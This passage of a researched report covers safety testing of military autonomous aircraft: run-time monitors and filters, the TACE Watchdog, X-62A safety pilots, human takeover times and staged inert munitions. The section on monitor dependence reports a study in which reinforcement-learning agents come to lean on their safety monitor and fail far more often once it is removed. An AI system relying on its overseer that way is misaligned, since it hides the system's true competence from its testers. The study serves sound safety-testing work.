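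Showing that a monitor works correctly takes several kinds of evidence. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors, flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, that warned of dangerous mode changes such as switching to the autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers had a mathematical proof that the monitors' code was correct, but they relied on randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. Neither the proof nor the tests would reveal a wrongly chosen limit, and the same is true of the proofs for NASA's Safeguard.

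### Switches and filters

The four-step design above is called the Simplex architecture. The autonomy has full control until the monitor finds a problem, when the backup takes over completely. Engineers can check such a system fairly easily, but the change of control is abrupt. The system may also switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, a problem called chatter that can wear out the vehicle's moving parts.

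A filter changes the autonomy's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Engineers first define a safety function, h(x), where x stands for the vehicle's state, including its position and speed. The function is positive when the vehicle has room to spare, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy a barrier condition:

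dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets the safety margin shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. The filter picks the passing command closest to the one the autonomy issued.

Suppose a small drone flies towards a geofence at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so h is its distance from the fence minus 40 metres. With α set to 0.5 per second, the filter does not intervene 100 metres from the fence, where h is 60 metres and may fall at up to 30 metres per second. At 80 metres, h is 40 metres and may fall at up to 20 metres per second, which is the drone's speed, so the filter starts to brake gently. A Simplex switch with no allowance for delay would do nothing until the drone was 40 metres away, and then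 brake as hard as possible.

The filter makes the flight smoother, but in this example it starts changing the drone's behaviour twice as far from the fence. Testers who want to see more of the autonomy's own decisions can raise α. With α at 2 per second, the filter would not act until the drone was 50 metres from the fence, and would then have to brake much more sharply.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report the first flights of a barrier-based system on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024 they flew it on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that computers can fly. Their version blends the pilot's command with the command for a backup manoeuvre, which in these flights was a level 180-degree turn. The pilot's command passes through unchanged when the jet is far from any limit, and the backup's share rises smoothly towards 100% as the jet approaches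 one.

Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break the limits, which included a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet, a geofence and a maximum load of 4 g. The system held the altitude and geofence limits in the results that Singletary and colleagues present. The load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the system's model oversimplified how the real controls behaved. The jet also bobbed near an altitude limit while the pilot pushed against it, and the system intervened earlier than necessary above the floor.

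These flights are good evidence that a filter can handle deliberately unsafe commands on a fast jet, but the evidence is weaker for AI pilots because a human gave every command. Software may change its commands faster or in stranger patterns than a person would.

### The height needed to recover

Suppose an autonomous jet is descending at 100 metres per second when its monitor detects a problem. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to act, during which the jet descends 50 metres. The backup then pulls 5 g, as Auto GCAS does in the F-16. Gravity cancels 1 g, which leaves a net upward acceleration of 4 g, or 39.2 metres per second squared.

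Height lost = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × net acceleration)

The pull-up takes another 127 metres, so the jet loses about 180 metres in all. The monitor has to act at that height plus a margin for hills, errors in the measured height and the time needed to roll level. With a 50-metre margin, it acts at about 230 metres.

| Rate of descent | Net upward acceleration | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull-up | Total |
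|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 4 g | 25 m | 32 m | 57 m |
| 100 m/s | 4 g | 50 m | 127 m | 177 m |
| 200 m/s | 4 g | 100 m | 510 m | 610 m |
| 100 m/s | 1 g | 50 m | 510 m | 560 m |

Doubling the rate of descent more than triples the height lost. A weaker airframe also needs much more height to recover. A drone that can pull only 2 g needs 560 metres to recover from a dive that the F-16 could pull out of in 177 metres. All these figures are based on a pull straight up, so recovering from a steep dive would take more height than the table shows.

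The test never shows what the autonomy would have done below the height at which the monitor acts. The software might have pulled up by itself at 200 metres or flown into the ground. As with a mock geofence, testers can recover some of this information by giving the autonomy a simulated ground surface, for example at 1,500 metres, while the monitor still works from the real one. This works only if the autonomy takes its terrain from a map or data feed that testers can change. A drone that estimates its height with a camera would still measure from the real ground.

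### The TACE Watchdog

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments) to test autonomy. Its central part is the Watchdog, a monitor aboard the aircraft that sits between the autonomy and the autopilot. The Atlantic Test Ranges used only part of TACE, to keep drones inside a corridor.

Before a flight, the test director sets the limits and chooses a remedy for each, such as flying to a safe holding point. During the flight, the Watchdog compares data from the aircraft with those limits. If the aircraft breaks one, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy and sends commands straight to the autopilot. Lutz and colleagues call this the "Al Haig button", after the US Secretary of State who declared himself in charge after the 1981 shooting of President Reagan.

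After a takeover, the director can pause the test, review what happened, and decide whether to resume it, repeat it with changes, or move on to the next one. The design also requires that an operator be able to fly the aircraft directly through its ordinary control link.

Test staff at Edwards Air Force Base in California ran the autonomy and the Watchdog on separate Raspberry Pi computers, which are small and cheap, so that a fault in the autonomy could not disable the Watchdog. The aircraft was the Lynx, a small hand-launched drone.

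TACE can also send the autonomy data about vehicles and other objects simulated by software on the ground, as if the drone's own sensors had detected them. A drone in flight can then follow a simulated truck, so nobody has to drive a real one beneath a drone running new software. This is a simple form of live-virtual-constructive (LVC) testing, which mixes real vehicles with simulated ones.

In one trial, two Lynx drones left the same holding point to search for a simulated ground vehicle driving round a loop. The drone that found the vehicle sent the position to the other, which flew to join it. When the second drone came closer to the first than the limit allowed, the Watchdog intervened, and both drones stopped tracking the vehicle and flew to different holding points.

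The team completed ten trial scenarios, or "vignettes", in support of testing at Edwards, each harder than the last. They covered four kinds of limit:

- the minimum distance from other live aircraft
- loss of the control link
- the aircraft's own limits, such as its maximum bank angle
- geographical boundaries, both around the test area and around no-go zones inside it

Lutz and colleagues judged the trials a success and rated TACE at technology readiness level 6, which usually means that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. They don't report how many times the Watchdog intervened, how far the drones went past each limit, or whether any takeovers were missed or needless. The trials also used a stand-in for the autonomy, called the Autonomy Tool Kit, rather than a company's unfamiliar new software. They therefore show that the Watchdog can enforce several kinds of limit, but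 not how reliably.

It is also unclear how many of the ten scenarios took place in the air at Edwards. Lutz and colleagues described them in 2018, but *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) dates the Edwards team's first autonomy flight test, which used TACE, to 26–28 February 2019. According to SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system*, the team showed over three days of flights that TACE could send the Lynx to a safe area when the aircraft approached a virtual border. A photograph in Edwards Air Force Base's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* shows engineers preparing an uncrewed jet for a TACE flight that July. A jet is a harder test because it leaves less time to react.

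The 2018 Watchdog was less independent of the aircraft than the monitor first proposed. Scheidt's (2016) patent, *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, describes a monitor with navigation equipment and a radio separate from the vehicle's. The 2018 Watchdog judged the aircraft's behaviour from the aircraft's own data, so even on its own processor, it could rely on the same wrong position as the autonomy. Slides by Lowman and Van Besien (2017) list a connection between TACE and range radars, which could provide an independent check if the range used them for that purpose.

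### Monitors in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force later adopted TACE for Autonomy Prime, a programme for quick, low-cost trials of new autonomy. Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* says the system will act as the monitor for the programme's test aircraft and simulate their surroundings.

The Department of Defense guidebook, published in September 2025, lists RTA among its methods for running tests and gives TACE as a resource. It says monitors will let testers try more aggressive experiments, and notes that several programmes could reuse the same monitor. It also warns that a monitor complicates the vehicle's software, uses computing power that other functions may need, and must itself be checked. It describes defining a safety boundary that depends on many variables, and comparing the vehicle with it in real time, as a "significant challenge". Given those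 difficulties, the guidebook's claim that RTA allows exploration "without the risk of catastrophic failures" is too strong.

Civil standards take a similar approach. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents RTA as an alternative way to meet safety requirements when developers can't fully assure a complex function during design. Shield AI, an American company whose Hivemind software flies uncrewed aircraft, is building a monitor to this standard.

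*Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) gives the company's own account of three stages of flight tests. In June 2025, a Cessna 170 light aircraft carried a ground-collision monitor that gave "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain. In August, the company connected the monitor to Hivemind on a remote-controlled Believer aircraft. Hivemind planned routes into simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened to prevent the collision. In November, a Bearhawk 5 flew with a second function that kept it away from other traffic. The tests covered overtaking, head-on, shallow crossing and climbing encounters. In another run, with traffic to its right and terrain in its way, the aircraft turned left and climbed.

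The August flights matter most for autonomy testing because software, not a person, was giving the dangerous commands. Logan does not report how many runs, false alarms or failures there were. The traffic function relied on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, so it could not detect an aircraft that wasn't transmitting. Shield AI planned to add a collision-avoidance function for such aircraft next, and to offer the monitor to customers by mid-2026.

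Researchers want monitors to interrupt tests less often. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) argues that the most valuable test data come from near a system's limits, where a cautious team would stop. It recommends that the monitor change the autonomy's commands there instead of ending the run, so that a short test window yields more data. On a range, this saves time and aircraft, but analysts must record each change so that they don't credit the autonomy with a manoeuvre that the monitor produced.

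### How monitors fail

A monitor can enforce only limits expressed as numbers. It is easy to program a rule such as "stay above 200 metres" but hard to program "don't get into a situation the crew can't handle". *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a statistical monitor that uses flights simulated in advance to estimate when a manoeuvre is likely to end badly, and warns the test pilot early enough to abort. Such a monitor can help where nobody can write an exact rule, but it may miss dangers that the simulations left out.

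Separate limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time, and the best escape from one danger may worsen the other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an approach that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. The aircraft might pull up to miss the ground but cross the boundary. That could be acceptable over an empty desert but not beside a town, so range staff need to know the order of priorities before they draw the boundaries. A single monitor that evaluates all the limits together can find better escapes, but it takes longer and costs more to build.

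A monitor with perfect logic can still fail if its sensor data is wrong. If the diving jet's height reading is 100 metres too high, a monitor that should act at 227 metres will act at a true height of 127 metres. The jet will then hit the ground while still descending at about 63 metres per second. If the autonomy uses the same reading, it can't be relied on to pull up earlier. Auto GCAS checks for failures in its supporting equipment because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

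*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways to protect drones whose satellite navigation has become unreliable. Both used the same worst-case estimate of where the aircraft might be. Filtering the drones' commands produced no measurable improvement in safety. The filter checked only one step ahead and interfered with avoidance manoeuvres that took several steps. Giving the estimate to the learned software and letting it choose its own response cut near mid-air collisions by 90%.

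That result is a reason not to assume that every filter makes a learned system safer. But correcting the inputs works only if the untrusted software responds well to them, and it requires an input range that the test is often meant to establish. A team could correct the inputs and still keep an independent monitor for the outer limits.

Auto GCAS's designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, because pilots would not accept a system that kept taking over needlessly. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash.

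A range testing an uncrewed aircraft should accept more needless takeovers by the monitor than a fighter squadron would. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment to take over partly because pilots usually save themselves, and new autonomy has no record of doing so reliably.

The last risk arises when the monitor returns control to the autonomy. In an unlatched design, this happens as soon as the vehicle is back inside the safe set. If the autonomy then repeats the command that caused the takeover, control can switch repeatedly between it and the backup. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition. Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground, while other systems require a person to approve the return of control.

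Being clear of the limit may not be enough reason to return control to new autonomy. If the two Lynx drones had gone back to tracking the same simulated vehicle with the same instructions, they could have flown towards each other again. The autonomy may also have kept planning during the takeover as if the vehicle were following its commands, and its first command afterwards could then be a sharp turn. A careful handback rule would require the vehicle to be well inside its limits and the autonomy's current command to be safe. It would also give the test director time to find out what went wrong.

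### Software that depends on its monitor

Developers train some autonomous systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives rewards for good results. They can include a monitor during training to prevent crashes, but the program may then learn to rely on the monitor instead of learning to be safe by itself.

For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 programs, known as agents, to find out how often this happens. The tasks, all simulated, were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. After training, the researchers tested each agent 100 times, with the monitor on and off. The table shows average success rates for one learning method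 and one type of Simplex monitor.

| Task | Penalty during training when the monitor intervened | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents depended most clearly on the monitor in two-dimensional docking, where success fell from 92% to 34% without it. An agent that never crashes in training gets little information about which speeds are dangerous. Penalising agents whenever the monitor intervened made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Agents with identical training set-ups but different random starting values sometimes differed in whether they became dependent.

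Of the monitor types, Hamilton and colleagues found that Simplex monitors with a precalculated safe set worked best for training. They suggest that a Simplex monitor, which works as a switch, leaves the agent free to explore until the last moment, while a filter steers it away from the limits and gives it less varied experience. Agents trained without a monitor, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, were consistently among the best performers. Training this way is acceptable in simulation but not in a real aircraft.

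These tasks are far simpler than flying a combat drone, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a good result with the monitor on can be very misleading about how the agent performs alone. *Learning When to Act* (2026) found another form of reliance. With a monitor, its agents learned to control simple simulated systems with fewer commands, and rewards alone could not reproduce that behaviour. This dependence may be acceptable if the monitor is a permanent part of the product.

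A range should ask whether developers trained the autonomy software with a monitor and whether the vehicle will keep that monitor in service. If it won't, the team should compare the software's performance in simulation with the monitor on and off. A large drop in performance with the monitor off would be a reason to change the training before the vehicle flies.

### Why target choice is harder to monitor

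Limits on motion suit a monitor because instruments can measure height, speed and position, and the monitor can use physics to predict how they will change over the next few seconds. The vehicle also approaches most of these limits gradually, so the monitor has time to act. In the recovery example, a few numbers were enough to calculate the last safe moment, regardless of the autonomy's goal.

A run-time monitor cannot easily catch a wrong choice of target, because no instrument measures whether a vehicle is a tank or a camera truck. The monitor would have to recognise the object itself, which could take a second learned program as complicated as the one it checks. If developers trained both programs on similar pictures, both might make the same mistake. The label can also change from "truck" to "tank" between one camera frame and the next, whereas a barrier condition relies on a steady approach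 to a limit.

The 2026 spacecraft framework includes watchdogs that monitor the autonomy software's confidence in its choices. Low confidence is a possible warning sign, but a learned program can assign high confidence to a wrong choice. A high confidence threshold would block many correct choices and still let some mistakes through.

The safe response is often easier for targeting than for flight, because the monitor can block the weapon from firing. The hard part is determining when to block it. A missile must be blocked before it leaves the aircraft, unless it has its own way to abort.

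*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a simpler version of the problem in simulated traffic. It tests whether different monitors keep a car out of restricted areas and able to complete its route when its planning software receives faulty mission commands. A monitor that prevents only collisions could still let the car drive to the wrong place. The simulation defines the restricted areas and required checkpoints in advance, but nobody can provide a complete list of legitimate targets for a war.

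Staff at a test range know where people and equipment are supposed to be, so they can put a tracking device on every camera truck, safety boat and chase aircraft and program the monitor to block any shot aimed too close to one of them. If the weapon is dangerous within 300 metres and the tracking error is 10 metres, the monitor blocks any aim point within 310 metres of a tracking device, plus an allowance for the weapon's miss distance and for movement before impact. A simple monitor can do this because it only has to check distances, not judge whether the target is the right one. The rule does not protect a trespasser without a tracker, so the range still has to clear the weapon's hazard area.

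## Safety pilots and other human takeover

A monitor can miss a danger that nobody listed in advance, so many test teams also rely on a safety pilot to notice it and take over. But people react much more slowly than computers, so a safety pilot is useful only if the test leaves enough time for the pilot to react.

The best-documented example is the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested their filter. AI agents first flew it in December 2022 and have since flown it in mock dogfights against human pilots.

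### The crew and the safety trips

The X-62A has two seats and two flight control systems. The US Air Force received it in 1995, under the name VISTA, to imitate how other aircraft fly. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) explains that experimental software runs in the second control system, alongside the normal F-16 system, and that the safety pilot in the back seat can take over at any time. According to *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a brochure from Calspan, which helps to run the aircraft, the pilot in command also sits in the back, so the person in front need not be qualified on the aircraft. AI agents now send their commands through the experimental system.

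An automatic monitor with fourfold redundancy backs up the safety pilot. The Air Current reports that the monitor checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that things still seem to be going wrong for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve.

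This arrangement lets the team fly immature software. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the trips let engineers change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that the team has also loaded new software while the jet waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent in the air.

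Gray said that every one of these tests was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. The rating covers the agent together with the trips and the safety pilot, so it would not apply to the same agent in an uncrewed aircraft that had neither.

### From simulated opponents to crewed jets

AI agents made their first 12 flights in the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran the dogfighting programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the simulations originally had no rule against overloading the airframe and that developers added one before the live flights.

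The programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of software over that period. It is unclear whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. The Air Force's official release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), gives 21 as the total, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began.

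In September 2023 the X-62A, under AI control, flew against a crewed F-16. The team used a build-up approach, moving from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to head-on passes. This order makes sense because the human attacker largely controls the spacing while the AI defends, the AI decides how close to get when it attacks, and a head-on pass leaves both sides the least time to correct a mistake.

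Shield AI supplied one of the agents, and its *Autonomy for the World* gives two of the criteria for stopping a fight. The aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. On early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers added this to its training. The company says precision and safety improved straight away.

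In May 2024, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall rode in the front seat for another mock fight. The two jets flew within 1,000 feet of each other, according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

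In these earlier tests, a human operator locked on to the target while the AI flew. In April 2026, in a test series called HAVE HEAT, an AI agent used live infrared sensor data to lock on to a crewed T-38 jet by itself and intercept it, 27 times in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

The live sensor makes the test more realistic but gives the safety pilot more to check. An agent that locks on to the wrong aircraft can chase it without breaking a limit on height, speed or load. The pilot therefore needs to see which aircraft the agent is tracking as well as where the jet is going. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Air Force tried updated rules to keep agents within limits set by the operator. The Air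 Force did not announce how well the rules worked.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, pointed out that the X-62A tests lacked real sensors, contested conditions and uncooperative adversaries. A year later, HAVE HEAT, which involved intercepting a T-38 over a test range, filled one of these gaps but left most of them open.

### What "no intervention" means

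Safety pilots did not use the disengage switch during the September 2023 dogfights, according to Kohler. DARPA's programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights either. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the programme also recorded no violations of the training rules that human pilots follow. The lack of violations is more informative than the lack of takeovers, because a pilot can break a rule well before a situation becomes an emergency.

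These results are good evidence that an AI agent can fly close to another fighter, under agreed rules, without alarming an experienced crew. They are much weaker evidence of how often a safety pilot would need to take over. By the method used earlier for crash rates, 21 flights without an intervention rule out only intervention rates above about one in seven flights. This limit also assumes that the software stayed the same, but engineers were reprogramming the agents almost daily.

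An automatic safety trip can end a dangerous manoeuvre before the safety pilot reaches for the switch, so a flight without a pilot intervention may still have included automatic ones. Officials have not published the number of trips. The pilot of the opposing F-16 could also turn away or stop the fight. To judge the agent by itself, a range would need to know the number of trips, the closest approaches, and any manoeuvres that the opposing pilot made for safety.

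The word "intervention" also needs a definition. In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School flew Have Remy, a project in which agents steered the X-62A away from simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin, which built the agents, said they flew more than 100 test points at just under 6 g without pilot intervention, according to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*. But according to Aerospace America, the crew took back the controls at the end of each run, once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters. The accounts can both be true if Lockheed Martin didn't count routine handovers as interventions. However, taking over because the agent exceeded safety parameters is not routine, and neither account gives the number of runs that ended that way.

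### How much time the pilot has

In the head-on passes of 2023 the jets came as close as 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler doesn't specify whether this was the speed of each jet or the speed at which the gap between them closed. It was probably the closing speed, since two jets flying at 600 miles per hour towards each other would produce it, and Kendall's jet later flew at a little over 550. At 1,200 miles per hour the gap shrinks by 1,760 feet every second:

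Time available = 2,000 ÷ 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds

If each jet was flying at 1,200 miles per hour, the time halves.

Research on automated cars provides many measured takeover times for comparison. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review, found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A separate set of 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press the takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control.

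| Takeover time | Seconds | Distance the jets close |
|---|---|---|
| Average of manufacturers' cases | 1.14 | 0.6 km |
| Average in the literature | 2.72 | 1.5 km |
| Reacting, then regaining control | 7.01 | 3.8 km |
| Slowest study average | 19.79 | 10.6 km |

Test pilots should do better than most drivers, because they are trained, briefed and watching for trouble. But many of the drivers were responding to an alert, while a safety pilot may have to decide without one whether the AI is making a mistake or just an unusual move.

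After taking control, the safety pilot also needs time to move the aircraft clear. Suppose two jets are heading straight for each other and the pilot pulls 5 g to one side. Moving 1,000 feet off the original line takes about 3.5 seconds, not counting the time needed to roll. If taking over takes 2.7 seconds, the pilot has to start reacting when the jets are 3.4 km apart. An automatic system that reacts in a tenth of a second still needs 1.9 km.

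At 2,000 feet, neither the pilot nor the monitor could restore that separation between jets on a collision course. The test team has to prevent this by planning passes to one side and enforcing a minimum predicted separation while the jets are still kilometres apart. A trip that only steadies the aircraft could leave it flying straight at its opponent.

Taking over from automation is also difficult in cars. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars that warned their drivers only about half a second before the car left the lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car in some situations. Those studies recommended stopping the car automatically without asking the driver to take over. A jet cannot stop in mid-air, but a safety trip also acts automatically,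 steadying the aircraft before the pilot takes over.

### Aboard, in a chase aircraft or on the ground

| Where the safety pilot is | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Aboard | Feels the motion, sees outside and needs no radio link | A life is at risk, which limits the manoeuvres |
| In a chase aircraft | Sees the vehicle and its surroundings | Commands go by radio, and the chase aircraft can itself be hit |
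| On the ground | Faces no danger from a crash over the range | Depends on the link and has a narrower, delayed view |

A pilot aboard can recognise a false instrument reading by looking out of the window, as the Have Leash analysts assumed. But the crew's presence rules out test points where a late takeover would probably kill them, such as letting new software choose the aircraft's height near the ground. It also limits how hard and how long the aircraft can turn.

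A remote pilot can accept losing the aircraft but has less time to save it than a pilot on board. Over a geostationary satellite link, the video and command delays add up to about half a second, during which the jets in the head-on pass would come another 260 metres closer. The remote pilot can also lose the link altogether, as the Fire Scout's controllers did in 2010.

Some programmes test an agent in a crewed aircraft first, then in an uncrewed one. In a version of Kohler's release, an AFRL official described the X-62A as a way to explore new behaviours quickly, with uncrewed flights for "final validation". The Aviationist (2026) contrasts the crewed X-62A with the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat jet that staff operate from a control room. When an agent moves to the uncrewed aircraft, the range has to replace both the person in the back seat and the safety trips.

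Newer crewed testbeds have a simpler set-up than the X-62A. The US Air Force and DARPA have modified six ordinary F-16s for a programme called VENOM, and an AI agent first controlled one in July 2026. A human pilot flew the take-off and stood ready to take over, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). DARPA (2026) describes a single switch that moves control between pilot and AI. The modifications leave the jet's core software unchanged, so its existing protections may still work, but DARPA mentions no counterpart to the X-62A's 200-limit system.

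AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes a test pilot flying solo. VENOM pilots watch the agent and make sure the flight meets its test objectives, jobs that a crew of two can share. DARPA plans to use the jets for tests with several aircraft at once, which will give each pilot more to watch.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the defence company Helsing, control a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The flights took place over the Baltic with a safety pilot aboard, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. On the third flight, Centaur's opponent was a crewed Gripen D.

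The Gripen fights took place beyond visual range, which gives the safety pilot much more time to react. Two jets 40 km apart that close at 1,200 miles per hour take about 75 seconds to meet. The flights are useful evidence about long-range tactics and handing over control, but they did not put the safety pilot under the time pressure of a close dogfight.

### How takeovers fail

A safety pilot spends most of a successful test monitoring without intervening, which people do badly. Supervisors of reliable automation find it harder to predict what the system will do and to work out what has gone wrong, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. A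 long record of flights without intervention can make this worse by giving the next pilot less reason to expect trouble.

Short runs help the crew know when to take over. In Have Remy, the crew started each run by pressing "go" on a tablet and knew to take over when the missile engagement ended. A supervisor watching a drone patrol by itself for six hours has no such cues, so the team should rotate supervisors and rely more on automatic limits.

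Surprise slows even an attentive pilot. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes a study in which Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots on a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure. When an event was unexpected, the pilots responded more slowly and followed the correct procedure less well. Urgency doesn't necessarily make up for these effects. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers in more urgent situations reacted sooner but handled the car more roughly and took longer to complete the takeover.

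AI agents can be surprising without malfunctioning. On one Have Remy flight, the agent turned left by banking right and pushing, instead of banking left and pulling as a pilot would, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A safety pilot then has to decide whether the manoeuvre is dangerous or just odd, and may find it harder to reach a switch while floating. The students had watched the agents fly the planned manoeuvres in a simulator beforehand, which is an easy way to reduce surprise but helps less if the agent behaves differently in the air.

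When it is unclear who should take over, people can lose the few seconds they have left to act. An X-62A dogfight involves two people aboard, an AI agent, an automatic monitor and an opposing pilot, and each person may assume that someone else will act. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* lists breakdowns in teamwork and confusion about the automation's mode among the problems that crews have in emergencies. Before take-off, the team should name one person to take the controls and agree that anyone can stop the run. An unmistakable signal should show whether the human or the AI is flying.

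Authority over weapons needs the same clarity. Defence Industry Europe reported that Centaur issued "fire commands" on the Gripen flights, while Breaking Defense reported that it cued the pilot to fire. The difference had no consequences because the weapons were simulated. In a live shot, it would determine whether the pilot had to approve a launch or had to act quickly enough to prevent one.

A correct decision to abort can also come too late. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes six flights in which a small interceptor drone attacked a stationary virtual target. In two of them, the pilot switched off the learned controller just before the drone reached the target, but the drone still passed through the target without any stick input from the pilot. Against a real aircraft, both flights could have ended in a collision.

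On three of the other runs, the drone turned aggressively after passing the target, to get it back into view. In training, the simulation had stopped once the drone passed the target. A safety pilot who relaxes when a run seems to be over may therefore do so just as the software enters a situation it was not trained for.

Test teams can deal with late aborts by setting the abort distance in advance. The small drone in the earlier filter example, flying at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to brake. If its pilot takes 2.7 seconds to react, it covers another 54 metres first. The pilot would have to begin the abort at least 94 metres from a real target, before it was clear whether the drone was going to turn away by itself.

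## Inert, telemetry and surrogate munitions

If a safety pilot reacts too late to stop a shot, the harm depends on what the weapon contains. Test teams therefore begin with weapons that can't explode or can't leave the vehicle, and add the dangerous parts in stages. Every substitute leaves something out of the test, so a successful shot may have tested only some of the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

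Four uncrewed jets designed to fight alongside crewed aircraft fired their first air-to-air missiles between November 2025 and November 2026: Turkey's Kızılelma, Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and the American YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A.

### From a simulated shot to a live warhead

The table gives the usual order. The fuze is the part of a weapon that sets off the warhead.

| Stage | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
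|---|---|---|
| Simulated shot | Finding, tracking and choosing a target, and authorising the attack | Release, motor, homing, fuze and warhead |
| Captive carriage of an inert round that stays on the aircraft | Loading, handling in flight, and the data link between aircraft and missile | Release and everything after it |
| Release of an inert round with no motor | The release mechanism, and whether the weapon falls clear | Motor, homing, fuze and warhead |
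| Powered telemetry round with no warhead | Release, motor and steering; with a real target, also homing and the fuze's timing | The explosion and most of the evidence about damage |
| Live warhead | The whole chain, if the target is real and the vehicle has to find it | Detailed measurements, if the warhead leaves no room for instruments |

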